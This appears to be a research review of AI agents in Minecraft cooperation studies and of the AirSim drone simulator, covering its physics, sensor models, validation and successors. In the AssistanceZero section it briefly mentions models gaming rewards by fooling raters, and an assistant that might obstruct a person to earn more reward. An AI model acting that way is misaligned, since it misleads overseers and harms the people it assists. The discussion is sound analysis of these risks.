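The task resembles the stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *MARLO AI summer school* (Hofmann, 2018) reduces the task to a single choice between leaving and chasing. An agent that leaves gets 1 point whatever its partner does, while an agent that chases gets 5 if its partner also chases and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the probability that the partner will chase, chasing earns $5p$ points on average, so it is the better choice when $p$ is above 0.2.

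In the full game, the threshold depends on the distances. Suppose an exit is two steps away, so leaving now is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points. With a helpful partner, the agent can catch the pig in six steps and score 19. With a useless one, it gives up after six steps, walks four more to an exit, and ends on −5. Chasing is better if

$$19p - 5(1 - p) > 3,$$

which means $p$ must be above one third.

The partner in the contest was a program that took the shortest path to the pig in three quarters of games ("Focused") and moved at random in the rest ("Random"). *HogRider* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning agent, which updated its belief about the partner after every move.

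The obvious way to do this is Bayes' theorem, but it failed here for an instructive reason. Suppose the partner seems to turn away from the pig. A Focused partner never does that, so the belief that the partner is Random jumps from 25% to 100%, and no later move can bring it down. However, Xiong and colleagues noticed that Minecraft reported about a quarter of the partner's moves wrongly. They therefore replaced the probability that a partner of type $T$ makes move $a$ with

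$$P'(a \mid T) = (1 - P_u)\,P(a \mid T) + P_u\,P(a \mid u),$$

where $P_u$ is the chance of a wrong report and $P(a \mid u)$ is the chance that a wrong report shows move $a$. If wrong reports show each of the three possible moves equally often, the belief now rises only to 57%. HogRider also limited each update to between half and twice the old value, which in this case gives 46%.

HogRider recognised 58% of Focused partners with ordinary Bayesian updating. With both changes, it recognised 96%, and its average score rose from 2.46 to 2.75 points per step. The second-placed team scored 2.44 and the fifth-placed team 0.59.

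HogRider learned a separate table of action values for each type of partner. A game took several seconds in Minecraft, so Xiong and colleagues could not run many. They reduced about four million states to 60,000 by recording distances instead of exact positions, and they set the starting values using their own reasoning about the game.

Ten doctoral students who played the same game averaged 2.15 points per step. HogRider had a considerable advantage over them because its designers knew both types of partner and how often each appeared, and had trained it with each one. The contest mostly measured how quickly an agent could tell two familiar programs apart. Neither program reacted to HogRider's behaviour, whereas a person might head for the exit after seeing a teammate hesitate. Xiong and colleagues leave partners of unknown types to future research.

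Whether a person cooperates with an agent depends on the person's beliefs about it as well as on its skill. The 2025 paper *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* describes an earlier experiment with a simplified pig chase in a web browser. The experimenters told participants that the AI had learned by observing people of a certain race. The paper reports that performance depended on how this label combined with the participant's own race.

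### Building from instructions

In the pig chase, the agents could communicate only by moving, but building tasks add language. The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus of 2019 contains 509 text-chat conversations between pairs of people playing an architect and a builder, with a log of the blocks placed during each one. Only the architect could see the target structure, and only the builder could place blocks.

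The log links each sentence to an action. If the architect types "now put two more on top of the red one", a researcher can check which red block the builder chose. A program learning to play the builder must interpret instructions that depend on what both players can see and what they said earlier.

In the IGLU competitions of 2021 and 2022, programs built block structures from instructions, and the second competition also covered when a builder should ask for clarification. The organisers released a small block world that runs without Minecraft, since stacking coloured blocks doesn't need the rest of the game. Scoring builders against a recorded human can penalise sensible answers, because there are many good ways to follow an instruction like "build a small tower".

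### Letting people judge the result

The MineRL BASALT competitions used human judges to score agents on four tasks that are easy to describe but hard to write a reward for: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, building an animal pen in a village, and building a house that matches the village. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task. Judges watched videos of two players attempting the same task and chose which did better. A rating system similar to Elo turned these choices into a ranking.

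In the 2022 contest, human players still ranked above the submitted agents. The rankings are relative, so an agent can build a poor house and still rank first among the programs. They also reflect only what the judges notice on video. But a reward written in code would have been worse for these tasks, because an agent could earn it with any pile of blocks that met its conditions.

### Search-and-rescue teams

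The largest studies of people in Minecraft come from Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It aimed to build software advisers with a theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people know and intend. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) lists five versions of the programme's Minecraft world, all built on Malmo.

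In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested six AI systems as observers of human teams. The study used data from 64 teams of three people, each of which carried out two 15-minute missions in a damaged building. A medic could treat an ordinary victim in 7.5 seconds for 10 points. A critical victim was worth 50 points, but all three players had to gather to wake the victim before a medic could start treatment. Teams therefore had to decide when the extra points justified interrupting everyone's work.

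The experimenters designed the task to cause misunderstandings. Each player had a different incomplete map. Players could leave numbered markers for each other, but one player's key swapped the meanings of two markers. Two players read marker 1 as "no victim here", while the third read it as "regular victim here".

This set-up is a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must predict where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. When a teammate leaves marker 1 at an empty room, an observer who tracks the third player's beliefs will predict that the player goes in, while one who considers only what is in the room will predict that the player walks past.

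The AI systems and a few human observers judged four things: the team's final score, each player's map, each player's marker key, and whether the player with the odd key would enter a room. The human observers were more accurate on all four. On average they beat guessing by 0.47 and the AI systems by 0.35, on measures where 1 is perfect. The AI systems were further behind on false beliefs than on final scores.

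The size of the gap is uncertain. The study had only three human observers, and only two for the room-entry test. The humans watched video and listened to the players talk, so they could hear the answer when a player said "I'll check this one", while the AI systems worked mainly from the game's event log. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the different data may explain part of the gap.

In the next study, the AI systems advised the teams. *TRIBE*, a 2026 analysis of the data, lists eight conditions: six AI advisers, a human adviser and no adviser. It tries to predict a team's performance from how its members communicate. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) does the same from transcripts of their speech, ignoring the game's log and the advisers. Recording everything made this reuse possible without requiring the original experimenters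 to foresee the question.

A later study used bomb disposal instead of rescue and ran 1,160 trials online. The AI advisers sent text messages, and players could choose from a set of replies. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) reports that teams with more potential for the task or for teamwork rated their adviser more highly. A team's actual performance had no significant effect on its rating, so such ratings are weak evidence that the advice helped.

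Adam Fouse of Aptima, the company that worked with Arizona State University on the programme, told ASU News that the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time was "a bit limited". Fouse thought that AI as a real-time team member was still in the future.

All the participants in the 64-team study already played Minecraft, 73% were male, and their average age was 22, so they were not typical of rescue workers. The experimenters recruited them through Reddit, Discord and a university mailing list. Later recruitment relied partly on Minecraft competitions with awards for high scorers, which probably attracted keen players. These recruitment methods produced far more data than most team studies have, but a rescue crew that has trained together for years may need different or less advice.

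### AssistanceZero and the assistance game

Unlike the ASIST advisers, which could only send messages, the assistant trained in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) builds alongside a person without being told what the person wants to build.

They describe the problem as an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the goal, $\theta$. The assistant has to infer it from what the human does. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, the shared reward at that step is

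$$r_t = R_\theta(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R),$$

and the two try to maximise the expected return.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, which rewards answers that people rate highly. A system trained that way can earn reward by fooling its raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the actual goal, so the assistant earns no reward for a wall that only looks finished.

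The goal in their task is a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. There are ten block types, including air, and more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 goals. The houses come from a collection that people built in Minecraft, and the researchers held some out for testing. An action that brings the grid closer to the goal earns 1 point, and one that moves it further away loses 1 point.

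If the assistant is right about a block with probability $p$, placing it earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average. A guess that is 40% likely to be right loses 0.2 points on average, so waiting is better. But the assistant can be fairly confident about jobs that need little knowledge, such as digging out a foundation once the person has outlined it.

PPO, the algorithm from many of the earlier experiments, failed at helping a human build a house. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It also received reward for the human's blocks, which it could barely influence. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for correct ones, raised its share of the house to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it might gain by stopping the person from building.

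### Planning with an uncertain goal

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the rules of the game and the winning condition. The building assistant isn't given the person's next action or the goal, so its network predicts both. One output gives the probability of each block type in every cell of the finished house, and another gives the probability of each action the person might take. Two more outputs suggest an action for the assistant and estimate the future reward.

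The search starts from the history $h$ of the game so far and chooses the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average result of trying the action, $N$ is how often the search has tried it, $\pi$ is the weight the network gives it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried. The program then draws a human action from its predictions, works out the resulting grid, and estimates the reward from its beliefs about the house. If it gives a cell an 80% chance of being stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The program repeats these steps until it reaches a new situation, estimates the future reward from there, and updates the averages along the path.

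Training makes the network more likely to suggest the actions that the search favored, and improves its predictions of the real houses and human actions. The network also needs a memory, because without one the assistant made no net progress on the house.

In tests with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The simulated human completed 71% of the goal alone, using 200 block actions. Together they completed 80%, and the human used 158. AssistanceZero did equally well when it skipped the search and acted on the network's suggestions, so its lead over PPO did not come from extra computing time during the game.

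### A simulated builder, then real ones

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated human, and much of their work went into choosing which simulation to use. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, and in half of those sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. They then compared several simulated builders with the real ones. The table shows how much of a house each completed alone.

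| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reward (PPO) | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-trained builder was far more efficient than human builders, and assistants trained with builders of this kind did worst. The builder trained only by imitation predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than people do. Adding search to imitation produced about human speed. This comparison measures behavioural fidelity directly, which few of the studies so far have done, although five people are a narrow basis for a model of how humans build.

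Laidlaw and colleagues next compared the assistant with two trained by imitation. The first learned from 10,000 games by a simulated builder, with the goal hidden, and acted when it could confidently predict the human's next move. The team compares it to code-completion software. The second was the same network after extra training on the recordings of the experienced human assistant, which follows a standard early stage in training chatbots.

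| Assistant | House completed | Human block actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Trained on a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had the advantage of having trained with the same simulated human used in this test. It could also practise as much as its designers wanted, whereas the second imitation assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy. The result shows that practice in an assistance game makes much better use of a few recordings than copying them does, but not how an assistant with thousands of expert sessions would compare. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test full training from human feedback, because they saw no easy way to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

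The study with real people avoids the first problem. Each of 16 participants built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the imitation assistant, once with AssistanceZero, and once with an expert human. The order varied so that improvement with practice would not favour one condition. Participants did not know which assistant they had.

Participants rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals are ±0.3 to 0.5 points, so AssistanceZero clearly beat the imitation assistant and probably fell short of the expert. Participants also used significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the participant broke a block or two, it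 removed the rest.

Sixteen people are enough to detect a difference this large, but too few to show whether the assistant helps beginners as much as experienced players. The participants also had a translucent blueprint to follow. People who design a house as they build it change their minds, and an assistant that assumes one fixed goal could keep building a plan they have abandoned.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the training in their own version of the block world, which is about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. When people played, the researchers connected this version to the real game through Malmo, so that players had familiar controls and could see the house.

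In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who interact over $T$ rounds. They prove that efficient algorithms can bring the pair's average reward towards at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would achieve. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee requires the human to follow a suitable learning algorithm too, which real people may not do.

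*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a smaller building task with two possible target shapes. The assistant should interpret each block in light of the person's whole strategy. Someone who knows the assistant is watching might first place a block that fits only one of the shapes, and an assistant that expects this can learn the goal from a single move. AssistanceZero's simulated builder never adapted its strategy to its assistant during training, so the assistant had little chance to learn from such hints.

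### Teams of language models

AssistanceZero's partners could not talk to it. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) studied teams of language models that could talk to each other, and found that they had trouble communicating. Its benchmark, MineCollab, gives two to five agents a cooking, crafting or construction task. The agents act through 47 ready-made commands, such as one for handing an item to a named player, so they don't have to work out individual movements.

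The jobs require cooperation because no agent has everything it needs. One may have the books for a bookshelf and another the planks. In construction, one agent may be able to work only with stone and another only with wood. The table gives the success rate for crafting and cooking, and for construction it gives how closely the building matched its blueprint.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
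|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Cooking | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Construction | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

White and colleagues withheld parts of the plan from agents to measure how much the need to communicate reduced performance. In one version, an agent that had to bake a potato had the recipe for a cake, while its teammate had the recipe for the potato. The agents now had to ask for instructions and pass them on, and performance fell by about 15%. The comparison is convincing because the ingredients and the cooking stayed the same. Some agents never asked for the plan, and others received it but failed to carry it out.

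Larger teams did much worse. Success in cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90% with two agents to below 30% with five. Agents cooked the same dish twice or competed for the furnace, and in construction some tore down walls that others had just built. Part of the decline may come from the platform, which lets an agent hold a conversation with only one other agent at a time. Five agents form ten pairs, compared with one pair for two agents, so information such as who has the milk takes longer to reach everyone. Repeating the tests with group chat would show how much this restriction matters.

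Newer models have replaced all three models in the table. The Gemini team's victory shows that four agents can now complete a very long task together, but the experiment did not test one agent working alone, so it does not measure what teamwork added.

*AgentWorld* (2026) argues that many benchmarks mix up collaboration with precise movement and block placement, so it tests teamwork in an online role-playing world instead. The best of four models completed 52% of its tasks, and less than a third of its agents' actions contributed to success. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026) uses Minecraft but adds time pressure, which penalises teams that talk for too long.

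*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) trains language models to work together in Minecraft and other settings. Each agent has only its own view and the messages it receives, and during training it also predicts what its partner will do. HogRider depended on the same kind of prediction, but it only had to distinguish between two possible partners.

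### Project Sid and societies of agents

*Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, reports Minecraft experiments with much larger groups of up to 500 language-model agents. It claims that the agents developed professions, followed and changed laws, and spread a religion. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

The tax experiment is the best controlled. Twenty-five agents lived under a law that required them to put 20% of their possessions in a community chest, and they deposited about that much. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes, and halfway through, the 25 voted on changes to the law. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and deposits fell to 9%. When the researchers kept the law fixed, deposits stayed the same despite the campaigning. With four runs per condition, it is reasonably clear that the written law, and not the campaigning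 alone, changed how much the agents deposited. But the agents were instructed to pay and received a signal when taxes were due, so their compliance is less surprising than it would be in people who would rather keep their money.

To study professions, the researchers put 30 agents with the same personality in a village for 20 minutes and repeated this three times. GPT-4o assigned each agent a role, such as farmer or guard, based on the goals the agent had written for itself. The roles were varied and lasting, and they matched what the agents did, with farmers gathering seeds and guards building fences. When the researchers removed the module that agents used to track each other's intentions, the roles became alike and changed often. This is decent evidence that the module matters, but weaker evidence that a division of labour emerged from village life, because the language model already contained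 information about villages. Villages with a military goal produced "scouts" and those with an artistic goal produced "curators", roles that a model could derive from the words in its instructions.

The religion result comes from one run with 500 agents, in which twenty priests preached Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. This measure also counts agents that reject the religion or mention spaghetti only as food. Agents could move from unconverted to indirect to direct convert but never back, so the number of converts could not fall. The steady growth in the report shows that the words spread, but it is weak evidence that agents came to believe in the religion.

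Altera also ran societies of more than 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the Minecraft server and agents sometimes stopped responding, so the researchers based their analysis of culture on the 500-agent run. They acknowledge that agents built on language models trained on human writing can't show how democracy or money would arise from nothing. White and colleagues mention that large groups on their platform show signs of forming societies, but they give no measurements.

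None of Project Sid's societies had a matching group of people to compare with. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) allows such a comparison on a smaller scale. It recreates an ASIST rescue mission in a two-dimensional world, with 35 victims and three language-model rescuers. After each run, the agents filled in a survey similar to the one the human players had answered. Researchers can therefore compare the agents' behaviour and answers with those of real teams before using agents in place of people.

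## AirSim and comparisons with real vehicles

A simulated vehicle is easier to check than a simulated society, which researchers must compare with a matching group of people. For a vehicle, they can send the same commands to a real one and measure how far apart the two end up. In *AirSim*, Shah, Dey and colleagues (2017) did this with a drone. They worked at Microsoft Research, which released AirSim as an open-source drone simulator and later added cars.

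Gazebo, one of the most popular robotics simulators at the time, had fallen behind game engines in rendering, and building large, detailed outdoor scenes in it was hard. Shah and colleagues wanted such scenes for drones that steer by camera, so they wrote AirSim as a plugin that adds a drone to any Unreal project. Researchers could then use the ready-made cities and landscapes in Unreal's asset store.

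### From motor command to movement

AirSim uses Unreal to draw the scene and detect collisions, but computes the flight with its own small physics engine. The engine is designed to run at 1,000 steps a second, 20 times Unity's default rate. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, needs the high rate because a controller must constantly correct its motors to keep it level.

Each cycle starts with the flight controller, which on a real drone is a program on a small circuit board. It takes a desired state, such as a forward tilt of 10 degrees, estimates the current state from the sensors, and sends a control signal to each motor. AirSim works with PX4, a common open-source flight controller. Researchers can also plug in the physical board for a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the board runs its normal code but receives sensor readings from the simulator and sends motor signals back to it.

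AirSim turns each control signal $u_i$, a number from 0 to 1, into a thrust $F_i$ and a torque (twisting force) $\tau_i$:

$$F_i = C_T\,\rho\,n^2 D^4\,u_i, \qquad \tau_i = \frac{C_{pow}\,\rho\,n^2 D^5}{2\pi}\,u_i$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $D$ is the propeller's diameter, $n$ is its top speed of rotation, and $C_T$ and $C_{pow}$ are constants that depend on the propeller's shape. Suppose $C_T$ is 0.11, the air density is 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, and a propeller 0.2286 metres across turns at up to 107 revolutions per second. At full power, each rotor then produces

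$$F = 0.11 \times 1.225 \times 107^2 \times 0.2286^4 \approx 4.2 \text{ newtons}.$$

Four rotors produce about 16.9 newtons of thrust at full control signal. A 1-kilogram drone weighs 9.81 newtons, so it hovers at a control signal of about 58%.

Shah and colleagues define the top speed in revolutions per minute, but anyone who reuses the formula needs to convert that speed to revolutions per second to get thrust in newtons. Without the conversion from 6,420 revolutions per minute to 107 per second, the calculated thrust of each small rotor would be enough to lift a tonne and a half.

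AirSim calculates air density from a standard model of the atmosphere. At 3,000 metres the air is about a quarter thinner, so the same drone needs 78% power to hover. AirSim also varies gravity with height. The change at 100 metres is only about 0.003%, but Shah and colleagues included it because it took almost no computation. They used a less exact model of the Earth's magnetic field, which a drone's compass relies on, because the best available model was too slow to run in real time.

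The next force is air resistance, or drag:

$$|F_d| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,|v|^2\,C_{lin}\,A$$

$A$ is the area that the drone presents to the air, $C_{lin}$ is its drag coefficient, and the force points against the velocity $v$. If the 1-kilogram drone tilts forward by 10 degrees and holds its height, its rotors push it forward with 1.73 newtons. If $C_{lin}A$ is 0.02 square metres, drag equals that push at about 12 metres per second, and the drone stops accelerating. AirSim treats the body as a rectangular box to calculate the drag on a spinning drone. This approximation is rough, but many physics engines use an arbitrary damping constant instead.

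AirSim adds up these forces and torques. With $m$ for mass, $\mathbf g$ for gravity, $I$ for the body's resistance to turning and $\boldsymbol\omega$ for its rate of turn, the linear and angular accelerations are

$$\mathbf a = \frac{\mathbf F_{net}}{m} + \mathbf g, \qquad \boldsymbol\alpha = I^{-1}\big(\boldsymbol\tau_{net} - \boldsymbol\omega \times (I\boldsymbol\omega)\big).$$

A method called Velocity Verlet then moves the drone forward by one time step $\Delta t$. With a prime marking values at the end of the step, the new velocity and position are

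$$\mathbf v' = \mathbf v + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf a + \mathbf a')\,\Delta t, \qquad \mathbf p' = \mathbf p + \big(\mathbf v + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf a\,\Delta t\big)\,\Delta t.$$

Suppose the controller raises the hovering drone's signals from 58% to 70%. Thrust rises to 11.8 newtons, and the drone accelerates upwards at about 2 metres per second squared. After one one-millisecond step, it has risen a thousandth of a millimetre, and after 100 steps, a centimetre.

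Velocity Verlet is exact when acceleration is constant. The simplest scheme, which updates velocity first and then position, overshoots slightly. With Unity's default step of 0.02 seconds, a drone accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² would travel 1.02 metres in the first second instead of the correct 1 metre.

Unreal reports collisions once per rendered frame, which is less often than AirSim updates its physics. At 50 frames a second, AirSim takes 20 physics steps between reports, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres. AirSim calculates a bounce with friction from the point, direction and depth of each impact. Shah and colleagues list richer collisions and ground contact among the things they had not yet simulated, so AirSim is good for detecting that a drone has hit something but poor for studying what happens next.

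### Noisy readings for the controller

At this point AirSim has the drone's exact position and motion, but a real controller never gets exact values. AirSim therefore degrades them. For the gyroscope, which measures the rate of turn, it calculates

$$\omega^{out}_t = \omega_t + \eta_t + b_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \epsilon_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is fresh random noise at every reading and $b_t$ is a bias that wanders as small random amounts $\epsilon_t$ accumulate. The accelerometer works in the same way. The barometer, which estimates height from air pressure, drifts over about an hour. Satellite positions typically arrive 200 milliseconds late, so a drone at 10 metres per second receives a position 2 metres behind it.

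The flight controller uses these readings to choose its next motor signals, and the cycle repeats. A second computer on the drone, the companion computer, often handles the slower work of analysing camera images and planning a route. AirSim sends this computer images from Unreal and accepts its commands through the same interface as a real drone, so researchers can move their software to a real drone without rewriting it.

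### The same commands in the air

Shah and colleagues tested AirSim against a small quadrotor that carried a Pixhawk, a circuit board that runs PX4. They measured the drone's physical properties and set up a simulated copy. They then gave both drones the same commands to fly a square with 5-metre sides and a circle with a 10-metre radius.

To compare the paths, they used the Hausdorff distance. For every point on one path, find the nearest point on the other, and keep the largest of these distances. Then do the same in the other direction and take the larger result:

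$$H(A,B) = \max\Big\{\max_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}|a-b|,\ \max_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A}|a-b|\Big\}$$

The largest gap between the simulated and real paths was 0.65 metres for the square and 1.47 metres for the circle. The typical gap was smaller. This measure ignores time, so a drone that flew exactly the right circle three seconds late would score 0. Shah and colleagues also plotted the positions against time but give no figure for the delay, though the curves look similar.

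The AirSim paper attributes the differences between the simulated and real flights to possible errors in the integration, approximations in the vehicle model and light wind. Measurement error may also have contributed, since the Pixhawk recorded the real flight with its own sensors. The paper does not compare two real flights of the same circle. If those differed by 1.4 metres, the simulator would be about as good as it could be, whereas a difference of 10 centimetres would mean that most of the 1.47 metres between the simulated and real circles came from the simulator.

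The flight controller also hides some errors in the simulator. If the real propellers produced 10% less thrust than the simulated ones, the drone would start to sink, but its controller would raise the power and the path would hardly change. Similar real and simulated paths therefore show that the drone, controller and simulator work well together, but they are weaker evidence that each of the simulator's formulas is right. Sending the same motor signals to both drones without any correction would test the formulas more strictly, though the real drone would probably crash within seconds.

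The sensor tests were more direct. On the ground, the simulated and real accelerometers had similar variance, 0.000178 and 0.000193 m²/s⁴. In flight, the variance was 0.00175 in simulation and 9.46 in reality, more than 5,000 times as high. The standard deviation of the real readings was about 3.1 m/s², nearly a third of gravity, compared with 0.04 in simulation. This is probably because a real airframe vibrates when its motors run, which AirSim did not model. The simulated barometer and compass matched the real ones well, but Shah and colleagues tested them by hand, lifting the barometer 178 centimetres and turning the drone on the ground, presumably with its motors off.

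A policy that reads the accelerometer directly could therefore do well in AirSim and fail within the first second of a real flight. Adding random noise during training would help, but using recordings from a real flight would be better, because vibration repeats at the speed of the motors and is easy to mistake for movement.

A comparison using one drone and two simple paths is enough to show that AirSim suits software that flies a drone slowly and keeps it a few metres from obstacles. It gives very little evidence about fast turns, strong wind or other drones. An error of 0.65 metres is also too large to approve a drone for flying through a window based on the simulator alone.

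Later work sometimes cites the flight test more favorably. Boroujerdian, Genc and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, repeat the two distances as evidence that AirSim simulates the drone "with little error". They list several missing sensor effects, such as lens distortion and buildings blocking satellite signals, but not the vibration.

One test cited as evidence of visual fidelity used an object detector trained on real photographs. In an Unreal scene, the detector's precision ranged from 1 down to 0.1 depending on the camera's height and angle. This result is hard to interpret without matching photographs, since the detector might do just as badly on a real street seen from above.

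### A real computer on a simulated drone

AirSim's errors matter less when a study is about something AirSim doesn't simulate. In *MAVBench* (Boroujerdian, Genc and colleagues, 2019), the same group studied how much a drone's onboard computer affects its flight. They connected AirSim to a real Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer that drones can carry. The flight, sensors and scenery were simulated, but the TX2 ran the actual software for tasks such as delivering a package or mapping a building, and took as long to run it as it would in the air.

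The TX2 computer uses about 10 watts, while the rotors of a typical drone use 300 to 400. But the computer's speed could change how long a mission takes by a factor of two, because a drone that takes longer to recognise an obstacle has to fly more slowly. Its rotors use power throughout the extra time. A recorded flight could not have shown this effect, because the drone's speed in a recording is fixed and can't respond to the computer.

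A 0.65-metre error in the path would barely affect such a result. The energy figures are less certain because they come from a formula that estimates power from speed and acceleration. In another test, the researchers added noise to the depth images that the drone used to avoid obstacles. Its performance at delivering packages fell by up to 90%, a weakness that tests with the default, clean images would not have shown.

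### AirSim after Microsoft

Microsoft announced in a notice, still included in copies of AirSim, that it would stop updating the project immediately, archive it, and release a new product called Project AirSim. HDIAC's *Microsoft Launches Project AirSim, an End-to-End Platform to Accelerate Autonomous Flight* (2022) dates the launch to 18 July 2022. The new product ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and served companies that build autonomous aircraft. Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform* confirms that the old code is still available but no longer updated.

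Microsoft then dropped the new product too. According to IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim*, former AirSim engineers at IAMAI continued the work. Their version runs on Unreal Engine 5 and is open source under the MIT License. Codex Laboratories' *Welcome to Colosseum, a successor of AirSim* describes another continuation, which also has an experimental Unity version.

Other groups changed AirSim to suit their own research. *AirSimAG* (2026), which adds ground robots that work with drones, lists several of these projects.

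| Version | Main addition |
|---|---|
| AirSim-W | Wildlife monitoring |
| Cosys-AirSim | Sensors for industrial projects |
| ASVSim | Autonomous boats |
| AirSim360 | Panoramic cameras on drones |
| AirSimAG | Drones and ground robots together |

*Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written directions, includes CARLA-Air. It runs AirSim and the driving simulator CARLA in a single copy of Unreal, so a drone can follow a car through traffic.

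The original AirSim runs on a real-time clock, which users can speed up or slow down, while CARLA can also advance in fixed steps, according to *Cosys-AirSim* (2023). This is a weakness because a demanding scene can make the computer fall behind the clock, and the same test may then turn out differently on a slower machine. IAMAI Simulations' documentation describes a lockstep mode for PX4, in which the simulator and the flight controller advance together.

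*Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) describes a drone project that began on the original AirSim and switched to Project AirSim because it works with current versions of Unreal and is easier to extend. Others still use the original plugin. *AirZoo* (2026) combines it with Cesium, a tool that places real geography in Unreal, to produce aerial images for training vision systems. A program moves a virtual drone through a list of positions and, at each one, saves a picture, the distance to every visible surface and the camera's exact location. This work depends on the rendering and hardly at all on the flight physics, so the path errors and missing vibration would not affect its images.

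### E2E-Fly and the second simulator

By 2026 researchers had faster programs for training drones, and some used AirSim to check policies trained in other simulators. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that trains a policy in one simulator, checks it in AirSim, and then flies it on a real quadrotor.

Training takes place in VisFly, which can render up to 6,000 small depth images a second. VisFly's physics is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a slight change to the policy would change the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to estimate this from many attempts. On four tasks (hovering, landing, following a path and racing through gates), training took about 20 minutes on average with this method and 69 minutes with PPO. The method needs rewards that change smoothly, so it works poorly with a simple bonus for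 finishing. Sun and colleagues used PPO to train a fifth policy, which races among obstacles, and the differentiable method to train a sixth, which lands using a camera.

The policy then flies in AirSim unchanged. If it relies on a quirk of VisFly, as box surfing relied on a flaw in its simulator, it will probably fail there. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the two simulators can share an error. For example, both model the drone as a rigid body, so neither simulates vibration in the airframe.

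The third stage is an unusual hardware-in-the-loop test. A real drone flies in an empty room where cameras track its position. VisFly renders what the drone would see from that position in a scene full of obstacles, and the policy steers the drone around them. Because the obstacles are simulated, the drone doesn't hit anything if the policy makes a mistake. The set-ups described so far differ in which part is real.

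| Test | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| AirSim with a Pixhawk | Flight controller | Motors, air, sensors and scene |
| MAVBench | Companion computer | Flight controller, drone, sensors and scene |
| E2E-Fly in an empty room | Drone, air and motion sensors | Camera images and obstacles |

The E2E-Fly test avoids the physical reality gap, since the air and motors are real, but it can't reveal a visual one.

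Much of Sun and colleagues' work went into measuring the drone. They put a motor and propeller on a test stand, ran it from zero to full throttle and fitted a curve to the thrust. They also measured how quickly the motor responds. In their model, motor speed completes about 63% of any commanded change in 35 milliseconds, and thrust follows from the speed, whereas thrust responds instantly in the 2017 AirSim paper's formula. Sun and colleagues calculated the body's resistance to turning from a detailed digital model and estimated the error at under 10%.

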